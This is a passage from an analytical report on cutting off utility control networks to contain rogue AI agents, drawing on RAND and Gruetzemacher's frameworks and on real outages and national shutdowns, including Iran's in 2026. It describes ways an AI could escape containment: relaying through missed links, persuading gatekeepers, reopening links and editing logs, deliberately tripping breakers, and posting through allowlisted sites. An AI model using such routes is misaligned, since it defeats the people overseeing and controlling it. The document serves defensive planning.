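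Most of the obstacles he found don't apply to a power company that wants to protect its own control network. The company doesn't need foreign backbone providers or the twelve root operators to agree, and no one has to visit 1,500 exchanges. Its engineers can unplug its own equipment while everyone else stays online. The engineers can also rehearse the procedure, which nobody can do for the whole internet.

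A single forgotten connection can defeat a small partition as easily as a large one, and Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain an AI without removing it. A global shutdown would also cut off the network people need to coordinate the clean-up, while a company that isolates only its control network can still use the telephone and the internet elsewhere. Vermeer concludes that advance planning could make quick local, regional and national responses possible, instead of one drastic act with global effects.

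### How to tell whether a network is really cut off

Engineers need a way to check that a partition has worked, which is harder than it sounds. In *What Is The Internet?*, Baltra and Heidemann (2021) started from the more basic question of which piece would still be the internet if it broke apart.

Their answer, which they and two colleagues developed further in *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core* (2026), defines the internet's core by majority. They start with all the active public addresses that can reach one another, directly or through other addresses in the group. An address belongs to the core if it can exchange traffic directly, in both directions, with more than half of that group. Any two majorities must overlap, so there can be at most one core. If the internet broke into pieces and none kept a majority of the addresses, there would be no core.

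No country has close to a majority of active addresses in IPv4, the older and still widely used internet addressing system. The United States has about 21 per cent and China has 17 per cent, so if either left, the rest would still be the internet.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of disconnection. An island has lost contact with the core, but its computers can still communicate with one another. A peninsula can reach some parts of the core but not others. Successfully isolating a grid would make it an island, though doing it badly could easily leave a peninsula.

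Anyone who checks a peninsula from only one place may wrongly conclude that it is offline. For three hours starting on 23 October 2017, 1,716 blocks of addresses in five Polish networks were reachable from a measuring site in Los Angeles but not from four others. One carrier was accepting their traffic and then dropping it, while the route through another carrier still worked.

A longer-lasting gap exists between two large carriers, Hurricane Electric and Cogent. Since at least 2009 they have refused to exchange traffic directly in IPv6, the newer addressing system, so their IPv6 customers cannot reach each other. An agent could still relay messages between them if it controlled a computer that both sets of customers could reach. To keep agents out, a partition therefore has to remove every chain of relays as well as every direct route, including chains that pass through an engineer's laptop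 or a supplier's office.

Peninsulas, networks that can be reached from some places but not others, are also about as common as complete outages, according to repeated tests of five million blocks of addresses from six measuring sites. Most were short routing problems, but 7 per cent of the peninsulas accounted for 90 per cent of their total duration. Officials who found a peninsula would therefore struggle to tell a half-finished partition from an ordinary commercial dispute.

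Public measurements taken from outside also miss private addresses and machines behind firewalls, where control equipment normally sits. They can't distinguish an island from a network that has lost power, since neither responds. Operators need people inside the boundary to confirm that the grid is working, and tests in both directions to confirm that no traffic crosses it.

### The arithmetic of missed connections

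Suppose that a utility has 40 links to the outside and that its engineers close each one correctly with a probability of 0.99. If mistakes on different links are independent, the probability of closing all 40 is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The utility has a one-in-three chance of leaving at least one link open, even though its engineers rarely make mistakes. For a larger system with 1,000 links, the probability of a complete cut is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the engineers would miss ten links on average. The table shows that greater care greatly improves the odds of a complete cut.

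| Probability of closing each link | All 40 links closed | All 1,000 links closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably utilities close their links. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because mistakes often have a shared cause. If the inventory leaves out one supplier's mobile modems, all of them stay connected. Shared causes can make a complete cut more likely than the table suggests, but they can also make failures much worse. In the extreme case, where the links either all close or all stay open, the probability of a complete cut would be 0.99 for any number of links, but a failure would leave the whole boundary open.

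The calculation also leaves out links that nobody knows about. A 0.99 probability of closure makes sense for a cable on the engineers' list, but the probability is close to zero for a cable missing from it. A closed link also may not stay closed, because an agent inside the network could reopen it.

However, a missed link may not lead to a breach, because it might connect to a machine that can't control anything, or someone might close it before the agents find it. A follow-up test that caught nine out of ten missed links would move the utility from the first row of the table to the second. The testers would need to scan for live connections, because working only from the original inventory would repeat its omissions.

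Reducing the number of points that engineers must close is probably more effective than expecting them to close every link without error. If a utility routed all 40 links through three boundary points, and its engineers had a 0.99 probability of closing each point, the chance of complete disconnection would rise from 0.67 to 0.97. The utility would have to do this before the crisis and make sure that no link bypassed the three points. This method would not work for a global shutdown, because nobody can rebuild the internet to pass through so few points.

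### Circuit breakers and escalation

A utility that can close its network boundary still has to decide when to close and reopen it. In Gruetzemacher's framework for incidents in which people lose control of AI, these decisions depend on the cause. In an accidental incident, AI systems interact too quickly or depend on one another too closely for people to keep up, although none is trying to escape control. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

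For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that are installed in advance and can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves its safe range. Breaking the connection is often enough because it stops the dangerous interaction. He wants these systems to fail safe, so that a broken or compromised breaker leaves the network disconnected.

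Against an adversary he recommends escalating measures, borrowing from the graduated plans of nuclear strategy. People authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The steps fall into three classes:

- Class 0 affects no more than one data centre, for instance by isolating a particular system.
- Class 1 restricts networks, computing centres and robots. Network segmentation belongs here.
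- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, and accepts catastrophic harm to people in order to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is to use a class only when the incident would do about as much damage as the measure. Cutting a grid's data links while the power keeps flowing would do far less damage than shutting down the grid, so under his rule a government could do it much earlier. Preparing for such a cut might also spare the government from having to consider Class 2.

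The two approaches have opposite rules for reopening, and a grid seems to need something from each. It needs a circuit breaker's speed, because agents could arrive before officials have agreed on what is happening. It also needs the slower reset, because an agent could wait out a breaker that reconnects automatically after an hour. But an agent that learned what trips the breaker could trip it on purpose and force the utility back to manual operation. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so he does not explain how officials would tell an accident from an attack in time to choose. He also acknowledges that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that he has not addressed coordination between countries.

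The slower reset matters because containment does not remove an AI. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting the restrictions too early brings the original danger back, and the AI may have learned from its failed attempt. Even an AI that was switched off could restart by default when its machines came back on. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests keeping restarted systems in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them.

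Containment therefore gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. They could repair the flaws that let the AI in, or rebuild their systems from clean copies. Unlike the wider internet, a grid can also stay isolated while other networks reopen. Gruetzemacher notes that authorities could keep networks disconnected indefinitely after restoring power, although they would be strongly tempted to reconnect if the AI stayed quiet.

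Removal might also involve the AI tools that Vermeer described. His "hunter/killer AI" would spread through infected systems and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than pulses or shutdowns, but highly speculative, because a program powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Gruetzemacher would save them for removal, since they don't immediately cut off the rogue AI's power or computing. Engineers running an isolated grid would have good reason to hesitate to release a self-spreading program among their own control systems.

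### Whether a capable enough AI makes partition futile

Some people think this planning is pointless against an AI far more intelligent than any human. They expect such an AI to find a link that engineers had missed, invent a way across the gap, or persuade someone to let it through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested persuasion more than a decade ago by playing an AI that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers refused.

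In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that intelligence does not remove the limits set by computation, information theory and physics. Security engineers already build on such limits, and the two researchers hypothesize that safeguards against a superintelligent AI could do the same. These safeguards are meant to make an attack take more time, computing power and energy, and to raise the chance that someone notices it, but the researchers don't promise perfect protection.

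In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, try to keep a message from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt codes that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. To anyone without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so extra intelligence doesn't help AIvan read it.

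The example shows that some defences do not weaken as the attacker gets smarter, but secrecy alone does not keep a grid's lines working. The physical limit that matters most for a partition is that no sender, however clever, can get a signal from one network to another if no cable, radio link or person connects them.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many of the safeguards RAND recommends have already failed against humans. Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, got past an air gap, and an AI could persuade people to open a shielded room or hand over a key. The post adds that RAND expects defenders to keep re-evaluating their security, which could take years, too long if an AI is improving rapidly.

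These are good objections to relying on an air gap as a complete defence. But Stuxnet needed something to carry it across the gap, so it shows that the gap was incomplete, not that malware can overcome physical separation. The argument that partition is futile is stronger when a partition depends on people never making a mistake than when it depends on the absence of a physical connection.

The critic is more hopeful about requiring an AI to persuade several people. If reconnecting a grid takes three people in different places, and an AI has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each, it would persuade all three 0.8 per cent of the time, provided their decisions are independent. Requiring more people lowers the AI's chance of success, just as having more links to close lowered the engineers' chance. The protection is weaker if one forged message can fool all three people, or if the AI can keep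 trying. After 100 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 55 per cent, so the guards also need to report the first attempt and change the procedure.

The futility argument also assumes an opponent with almost unlimited ability, but a partition might have to stop something much weaker. The agents in July 2026 could break into a company's production systems, yet some of them just waited after Hugging Face revoked their keys. A boundary that would fail against a superintelligence could have kept those agents out of a substation, though it would do much less against an agent already inside.

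## What routing changes and routing accidents have shown

Vermeer had to work out in theory what would happen if large networks withdrew their routes, but operators have taken large networks off the internet several times, on purpose and by mistake. Most of Egypt's providers withdrew their routes in 2011. In 2022 two American backbone carriers, Cogent and Lumen, announced that they would stop serving Russia. Lumen (in 2020, when it was called CenturyLink), Facebook, and the Canadian telephone and internet company Rogers each took down their own networks by accident. Outsiders could time each change and measure its effects, although none of these companies was trying to contain an AI.

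| Event | Change | Time to take effect | What was lost | Time to recover | Tests it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Most providers withdrew their routes | Almost immediate | About 3,500 routes, nearly the whole country | About 5½ days | Cut in time; boundary holds |
| Cogent, March 2022 | Carrier ended service to some Russian networks | 5 minutes after its deadline | Eight networks' links to Cogent, with little effect on reachability | One large customer returned the following week | Boundary holds |
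| CenturyLink, August 2020 | Faulty rule blocked BGP | Minutes | 3.5 per cent of global traffic | 4½ to 5½ hours | Boundary holds |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command cut the backbone | Minutes | All of Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram | About 5½ hours | Cut in time; inside keeps working |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | 2 to 15 minutes | Service to more than 12 million customers | About 26 hours | Cut in time; inside keeps working |

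None of these events bears on whether the inside of a network is clean.

### Egypt withdraws its routes

At 22:34 UTC on 27 January 2011, just after midnight in Cairo, almost every route into Egypt disappeared. Cowie (2011), who worked at the route-monitoring company Renesys, wrote in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* that the government appeared to have ordered providers to shut their international connections. Tom's Hardware's *Egyptian Government Orders ISPs to Switch Off* quotes his count of about 3,500 withdrawn routes, which left the rest of the world with no valid path to the customers of Egypt's four main providers.

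The timing shows how fast providers can carry out such an order, but not how long the government took to organise it. The government also had only a few companies to deal with. The physical network stayed in place, and the fibre routes between Europe and Asia that cross Egypt seemed unaffected, which made the cut easy to reverse. Cowie (2011) reported in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a mailing-list thread among network engineers, that providers began to return at 09:29 UTC on 2 February. Within two hours, Egypt was announcing about 2,500 blocks of addresses again.

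One provider, Noor Group, at first kept all 83 of its routes, possibly because it served the stock exchange and a number of banks. It went offline on the evening of 31 January, as Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011) reported, so the boundary had a gap for four days. If any of the disconnected networks could still reach Noor inside Egypt, a computer on Noor's network could have relayed their traffic abroad. A government cutting off rogue AI would also face pressure to exempt its banks, and an AI agent would have reason to look for that exemption.

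### Russia stays connected

Egypt's providers disconnected themselves. When foreign companies stopped serving Russian networks after the invasion of Ukraine, they had far less effect.

Cogent, a Tier 1 network, sells transit, which is paid carriage to the rest of the internet. On 3 March 2022 it told its Russian customers that their service would end at 17:00 GMT the next day. Madory (2022), in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, observed that two large networks, VEON and Transtelecom, lost their Cogent links at 17:05 that day. But the state telecoms company Rostelecom, which he estimated was Cogent's largest Russian customer, was still using Cogent three days later. In October, Madory (2022), in *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine*, reported that Rostelecom had never lost its Cogent service and that VEON had regained its service the week after the cutoff. Lumen had also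 said it was disconnecting its network in Russia, in a statement printed by Krebs on Security (2022), but Madory found that this had no practical effect.

In *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?*, Aben (2022) compared the links between Russian networks and three of the largest carriers on 1 February and 19 March. Cogent lost eight links and added none, Lumen lost seven and added two, and Arelion lost 13 and added six. Aben doesn't list Arelion as having announced restrictions, so some of the change was probably ordinary business. Delays on Rostelecom and Transtelecom began to rise and fall with the time of day, which usually means a network is getting congested. Aben found little other change.

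He also tracked the effects of the London Internet Exchange cutting off Megafon, one of Russia's three big mobile operators, on 11 March. He picked a set of paths that had entered Russia through Megafon's port at the exchange. After the cut, about a quarter of them still went through Megafon, and the rest moved to other networks, some by way of exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. He saw no significant change in which destinations were reachable.

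A wider count comes from Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna (2022), in *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges*, which used data from five exchanges on four continents. Between 19 February and 29 April, each exchange lost sight of 11 per cent of Russian autonomous systems on average, but so many new ones appeared that the total went up. Ukraine also lost 11 per cent on average, and its networks were being bombed and hacked. (A network that disappears from one exchange may still be reachable another way, so these figures overstate the loss.)

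The Ukrainian figures show that a cut is easier when fewer networks carry the routes. The Amsterdam exchange had 12 Ukrainian networks connected to it directly and lost 10 per cent of the country's autonomous systems. London had only one that carried many routes. That network dropped out during a cyberattack in late March, and London lost 19 per cent over the whole period. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a utility with three boundary points is much easier to close off than one with 40.

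In eastern Ukraine, networks in Russian-held areas have relied almost entirely on Russian carriers since 2014. Madory found that a round trip between the two sides could take more than 100 milliseconds, nearly as long as one across the Pacific. The networks had lost their direct connections, but traffic still got through by a longer route.

The closest parallel to protecting a vital system came from Russia. On 26 February, with Russian government sites under attack, Rostelecom stopped announcing the routes of the state's online services platform to networks abroad. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Network Responses to Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, found other signs that Russian networks had withdrawn routes to keep foreigners out and protect against floods of hostile traffic. Such withdrawals are narrower than what Egypt did and need no cooperation from foreign carriers.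 Like any cut at a country's borders, though, they do not stop AI agents on computers inside the country.

### When a neighbour ignores a withdrawal

On 30 August 2020, CenturyLink sent its routers a faulty rule using Flowspec, a system that distributes traffic filters through BGP. The rule interfered with BGP, and the network failed within minutes. *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020) describes how this affected Cloudflare, which delivers websites and bought connections from CenturyLink. Cloudflare's systems moved its traffic to other carriers in 48 cities within eight minutes. Connection errors halved immediately and then fell to about a quarter of their peak.

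Global traffic dropped by 3.5 per cent, almost entirely because CenturyLink's own internet subscribers in the United States had gone offline. CenturyLink was one of the largest backbone carriers in the world, so the small drop supports Vermeer's doubt that seizing a few such carriers would shut down the internet.

CenturyLink also kept advertising routes that other networks had withdrawn. Traffic followed these stale routes into a network that couldn't deliver it, and Cloudflare couldn't correct them from outside. Several other large carriers cut their links to CenturyLink, apparently at its request, which would have given its overloaded routers fewer announcements to process. Prince puts the repair at about 14:30 UTC, while Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* puts the full recovery at about 15:30.

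A route withdrawal works only if the neighbour's routers act on it. In this case the stale routes delivered no traffic, but if the neighbour's network were healthy and the cable still connected, packets could keep reaching a utility that believed it had left the internet. The utility therefore has to isolate itself by blocking traffic on its own equipment or unplugging the cable, and withdraw its routes only as a courtesy to other networks.

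### Locked out by their own mistake

Facebook's engineers often take parts of its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres, offline for maintenance. On 4 October 2021 an engineer ran a command to check the backbone's available capacity, and the command disconnected all the data centres from one another. A tool that should have stopped it had a bug, as Facebook (2021) explained the next day.

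The company's DNS servers then made the outage worse. They were programmed to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that their local connection was at fault. This time they all lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, saw the routing changes begin at around 15:40 UTC. Some of Facebook's other addresses stayed reachable, but users couldn't look them up. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers to fail safe by disconnecting. Facebook's DNS servers responded to failure in this way, and a single fault caused all of them to disconnect.

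Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and their backup path was down too. Many of the tools they would have used to find the fault had stopped working because they depended on DNS. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Facebook had designed the routers to resist tampering, so they were hard to modify even for people on site. The company considered the extra security worth the slower recovery.

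The engineers then had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, which take a service or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing its entire backbone. Its main site was available again at about 21:20.

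Rogers had a longer outage on 8 July 2022. At 04:43 local time, its staff deleted a filter that limited how many routes some of its routers passed to the core of the network. The core routers began to fail within two minutes, and all were overwhelmed by 04:58. Rogers' mobile, home phone, internet and business services stopped across Canada. The main accounts are Rogers' letter to the country's telecoms regulator, *Response to RFIs* (2022), and the regulator's independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July* (2024).

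The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the work as high risk, but its scoring system lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and Rogers made the change without a laboratory test. A utility rehearsing a partition one site at a time could make the same mistake if it treats earlier harmless disconnections as proof that the next one is safe.

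Rogers controlled its routers through a management network that ran over the core. When the core failed, staff working remotely lost access to the equipment they needed to repair and to the error logs they needed to diagnose the fault. Their phones also used the Rogers network. Under a 2015 agreement, the company had SIM cards from its competitors for this situation, and Rogers says they let staff communicate in the early hours. Xona Partners found that there were too few of them, and that Rogers sent more to remote sites only after almost five hours. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. For a time Rogers could not rule out that it was under attack, and at 06:00 its technology chief warned two competitors, Bell and Telus, to watch for possible cyberattacks.

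The outage also shows that a partial network failure can cause extra harm. Rogers's mobile masts kept transmitting, so many customers' phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network to call emergency services. A Rogers radio station in London, Ontario, lost the link from its studio, but an MP3 player at the transmitter kept recorded programmes on the air until the early afternoon. Two of the company's stations in Whistler were silent for about 22 hours.

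During the Rogers outage, public routing data was a poor guide to which networks were reachable. *A deeper dive into the Rogers outage* (Madory, 2022) found that more than an hour into the failure, about 240 IPv4 routes were still visible around the world, although most carried no traffic. Later that morning, most of the withdrawn routes came back for an hour or more but still carried almost no traffic. A few dozen routes kept working throughout because traffic could reach them through competitors' networks. Anyone using public routing data to confirm a partition could have wrongly concluded either that the network was still connected or that it was completely cut off.

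### A separate path for controlling equipment

Out-of-band management means controlling network equipment over a path that doesn't depend on the network being managed. For example, an engineer might dial in through a mobile modem to a small server wired to a router's console port, and restart or reconfigure the router even if it had stopped passing traffic. In-band management sends those commands over the same network as ordinary traffic, which is cheaper and works well until that network fails.

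After the outage, Rogers built a separate management network with its own routers. At some sites, it also added connections from other telecoms companies that lead directly to the equipment's consoles. Xona Partners recommended adding satellite links as well.

Engineers who deliberately cut off a network need this even more than those repairing an accident. If a power company sends 200 substations a command to close their outside links, and the command travels over those same links, its engineers may lose contact with a substation before they know whether the cut worked. They then can't check for a link they missed, undo a mistake or reconnect the site later without driving there. Some routers also have a safety feature that restores the previous settings if an engineer loses access before confirming a change. Xona Partners noted that Rogers had not turned this feature on, and thought it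 unclear whether it would have helped. In a planned partition, the feature could quietly undo the cut unless the engineers confirm the change by another path or switch the feature off first.

But an attacker could also use the separate path to get in. Rogers's solution of using a competitor's line makes sense against accidents, because the two companies' networks are unlikely to fail together. Against an AI that may have reached the competitor's network, the same line would expose the controls of the most important routers. A utility would do better to run its management network over its own fibre or radio and end it in a control room inside the boundary. If it has to rent a line, it could keep the line unplugged and have someone on site connect it when needed. That would slow down repairs, as Facebook's security did, but it would prevent an agent elsewhere on the internet from connecting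 the line itself.

Whichever path the utility chooses, it has to test that path with the main network switched off. Facebook had a backup path and Rogers had continuity plans and drills, but neither company had discovered beforehand that these would fail when the whole network went down.

### Cuts that nobody tried to undo

These events are good evidence that an operator can take its own network off the internet in minutes, but much weaker evidence that the network would stay off. In the accidents, everyone involved wanted the network back and had no reason to hide what they were doing. In Egypt, the companies that withdrew the routes controlled the routers, and no intruder was using those routers to restore the routes.

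The rerouting of occupied Kherson's internet traffic comes closer to a hostile reconnection. According to Madory, every internet provider in the Ukrainian city sent its traffic through Russian carriers from 1 June 2022. Russia had to occupy the city first, but an agent with administrator access to a utility's routers might be able to redirect the utility's traffic remotely, as long as a physical link remained.

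Defenders might also be slow to notice a reopened link. When Rogers staff deleted a filter and took down the company's whole network, Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, even though nobody had tried to conceal the change. An agent that reopened one link and left everything else running would set off far fewer alarms, and if it could edit the logs, engineers might have no record to search.

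## National shutdowns in Iran, Russia and Xinjiang

Rogers restored its network in about a day, but Iran stayed offline for almost three months in 2026, and Xinjiang, a region in western China, for ten months from July 2009. Shutdowns this long show what keeps working inside a network cut off from the rest of the internet. They also test how well the boundary holds, because many people try to get around it.

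These governments wanted to stop people from organising protests or sending out videos, or in Russia's case to stop drones. None was trying to contain a computer program, and they could tolerate some leaks. They also had years to prepare. Their plans depended little on whether intruders were already inside the country's networks, so nobody had to find out. A utility facing AI agents would need a tighter boundary at shorter notice. It would also need its internal network to be free of intruders, and these shutdowns offer almost no evidence on that.

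### Iran's domestic network

Iran's National Information Network (NIN) is a state-controlled network that carries traffic between Iranian users and Iranian services. The project began nearly 20 years ago, according to *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) by the fact-checking site Factnameh. The state built data centres, promoted Iranian apps and made busy domestic services move their data onto the network. Its attempts to develop search engines have so far failed. Officials often presented the project as a way to speed up local services and save foreign currency. Factnameh thinks its main purpose is political control, including the power to cut off foreign sites while local ones keep working.

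In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, Madory (2026) recalls that he and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped the network in 2012 from servers inside Iran. They found that Iranian networks were exchanging traffic between private addresses, the kind used inside homes and offices. Routers on the public internet don't carry traffic to these addresses, so nobody abroad can open a connection to them directly, but a machine with both a private and a public address can still relay traffic.

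Almost all traffic between Iran and the rest of the world passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A research institute runs a smaller gateway, mainly for universities. Iran had therefore already reduced its boundary to a few points, the same step recommended for a utility based on the earlier arithmetic.

### Five shutdowns compared

Iran has cut itself off from the global internet five times since 2019. The table draws mainly on *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, and *IRAN* (2026) by Filterwatch, which belongs to a non-profit that works on human rights in Iran.

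| Shutdown | Length | How the state cut traffic | What stayed on inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 5 days to almost 2 weeks, depending on the account | Withdrew many routes and blocked other traffic | The domestic network, for most people |
| September–October 2022 | 13 evenings in a row, about 100 hours | Switched off mobile internet | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | 2½ to 4 days at its worst | Filtered traffic at the gateway | The domestic network and privileged SIM cards |
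| January 2026 | About 19 days | Withdrew IPv6 routes and filtered IPv4 traffic | Very little at first |
| February–May 2026 | 88 days | Filtered traffic at the gateway | The domestic network, with serious failures from March |

In 2022 Iran's government cut off the three main mobile operators from 4 p.m. until around midnight and left fixed lines on, which limited the damage to the economy. Some of the mobile traffic moved to the fixed lines.

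Iran's June 2025 shutdown, during a war with Israel, came closest to a partition that kept the internal network working. Traffic fell by as much as 97 per cent, but Iranians could still use the domestic network. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout (2025)* traced the blocking to a central gateway that gave false DNS answers, slowed connections and let through only certain kinds of traffic. The most severe restrictions lasted only a few days, and many people still reached the outside internet through virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a user's traffic in an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere.

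### How much of the cutting was route withdrawal

Published accounts appear to disagree about whether Iran withdrew its routes or blocked traffic in some other way, mostly because they describe different shutdowns or different versions of the internet's addressing system.

IODA calls route withdrawal the primary method used in 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of IPv4 address blocks with a visible route fell from 85.1 per cent to 54.7 per cent. More than half of the blocks still had a route, so the state must have stopped their traffic by other means. Madory likewise reported a mixture of route withdrawal and other methods.

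IODA recorded a dip in routes each night in 2022, while Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no change for that year. They used occasional snapshots of the whole country, which could easily miss a dip of a few hours on mobile networks.

The January 2026 shutdown started at 11:42 UTC on 8 January, when TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. Within minutes, the IPv6 address space that Iran announced had shrunk by 98.5 per cent. Filterwatch considers this preparation, because Iran's filters work better on IPv4. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) describes it as a possible warning sign but an unlikely cause of the later collapse. Most traffic used IPv4. Madory puts IPv6 at less than 1 per cent of the data entering Iran, while Cloudflare's figure before the withdrawal was about 12 per cent, counting only human-generated traffic on its own network.

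Iran's IPv4 routes mostly stayed in place. IODA still saw about 98 per cent of the country's IPv4 address space announced when almost every machine there had stopped responding. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compares the public measurements with private data from a foreign carrier and concludes that the routing changes were limited and brief, except for IPv6, and that filtering caused most of the outage. Route withdrawal was therefore a major tool in 2019 but a minor one in January 2026, and Cloudflare found no sign of it in the shutdown that began in February.

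A government that filters traffic can let chosen users through. Madory points out that if Iran had withdrawn its IPv4 routes, it would have become completely unreachable, like Egypt in 2011. Instead, TIC's gateway kept announcing those routes and dropped most of the packets sent to Iran. But filtering leaves the physical connection live, so an AI agent that gained access to the gateway's settings could approve its own traffic.

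Filtering also makes a cut harder to check from outside. Routing data showed neither the start nor the end of the 2026 shutdowns, and counts of visible machines were misleading. Censys, a company that scans the internet, normally sees about 935,000 machines in Iran, but it saw more than three million after each shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the extra ones to a device at the gateway that was replying for addresses with no machine behind them. Engineers who test a partition by sending signals through the boundary equipment are trusting that equipment, and an intruder who controlled it could fake the results.

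### When the inside failed too

Traffic into Iran began to collapse at 16:30 UTC on 8 January 2026, as protests spread. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*, measured a fall of nearly 90 per cent in the first half hour. The remaining traffic took until 18:45 to stop. Iran needed more than two hours to stop its traffic even with a gateway built for that purpose, and that doesn't include the time officials spent deciding.

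This time the domestic network, mobile phones and even landlines also went down, as did the "white SIM cards" that give officials and other favoured people unrestricted access. Prakash (2026), in *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, judged the shutdown far more severe than those of 2019 and 2022. The Internet Society (2026) found that many Iranian websites, including those of the main news agencies, had become unreachable from outside the country.

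Observers disagree about why the domestic network failed. According to IODA, Project Ainita, a group that studies Iran's internet, thinks the government acted in a rush and took the network down along with the foreign links. Filterwatch believes the government shut down its own network on purpose to stop information from spreading. White SIM cards stopped working, which favours the first explanation, since the state had issued them to people it wanted online. But text messages and phone calls don't depend on foreign internet links, so somebody probably chose to stop those.

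If the failure was an accident, a country that had spent well over a decade preparing still could not cut its outside links without breaking its domestic network. If it was deliberate, it shows what the government was willing to sacrifice, but engineers can learn little from it about how well the network would have coped.

The domestic network also failed unevenly. The Independent's *Iran in paralysis as internet blackout freezes banks and daily life* (2026) reported that it was down in some areas. Filterwatch describes a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure throughout the blackout and kept hundreds of thousands of people in touch. Some of the network therefore still worked, at least for people with software that could use it.

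Online card payments in Iran commonly depend on text messages, because the bank texts the customer a one-time code to approve the payment. Text messages were off from 8 January until about the 15th, so a payment that needed a code would have failed even if the bank's computers were working. The Independent reported that many people could not use ATMs, online banking or electronic payments, and that many shops and companies had effectively shut. There were also protests and violence at the time, so the shutdown can't account for every closed shop.

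Phone calls were little help as a fallback. The government blocked international calls, except for a few periods when it allowed some outgoing ones, and domestic landlines worked only intermittently. Where both mobiles and landlines had failed, nobody could have called an ambulance. There is little evidence about how hospitals were affected, partly because the blackout kept staff from telling anyone what was happening. By 14 January the authorities were letting some health platforms back online, along with banks and shopping apps, which suggests that the shutdown had cut off those platforms too.

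### Services return by allowlist

The government brought services back in stages, beginning with those it controlled most closely. Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January. Selected newsrooms and businesses got connections starting on the 16th. By the 17th, domestic services such as the ride-hailing app Snapp were working again. Google Search then became available on the two largest mobile networks, but Gmail and Google Meet were still blocked or unreliable.

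Wider access began to recover for good only on 27 January. On the two days before, Cloudflare saw traffic return and vanish again, sometimes several times in a day, and Filterwatch thinks officials were adjusting their filters. Aceto and colleagues count the shutdown as about ten days long because the first services returned on the 18th, nine days before most people got access back.

Iran restored access to foreign services through an allowlist, which included Google, Bing, Outlook, the Apple and Android app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT. Traders could apply for wider access through the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where they had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. On 12 February traffic was still at 58.9 per cent of its level before the shutdown.

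This list would have done little to contain an AI agent. GitHub lets anyone publish code and text, so an agent inside Iran could have fetched instructions from a GitHub page, or posted messages for copies of itself elsewhere, without breaking the filter's rules. A power company's allowlist could be much shorter, but any approved site where strangers can post data would create the same problem.

### The second shutdown of 2026

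Iran cut itself off again on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date this shutdown from 1 March because daily scans showed the collapse that day. Traffic measurements register a cut sooner, and both Cloudflare and Madory saw traffic fall at around 07:00 UTC on 28 February.

At first the domestic network kept running, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). Two weeks later it was in trouble. Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) describes what failed:

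- Bale, a messaging app, became unreachable for many users on 14 March, and Rubika, another popular app, was down by the next day. A third, Eitaa, ran so short of storage that it said it would delete files larger than 50 megabytes.
- Bank Melli and Bank Sepah had their online services down for more than a week from 9 March. Many ATMs had stopped working or run out of cash.
- A Tehran resident who reported a suspicious vehicle heard from the police that they could not check its number plate, because their own systems were offline. Another was unable to renew a passport.

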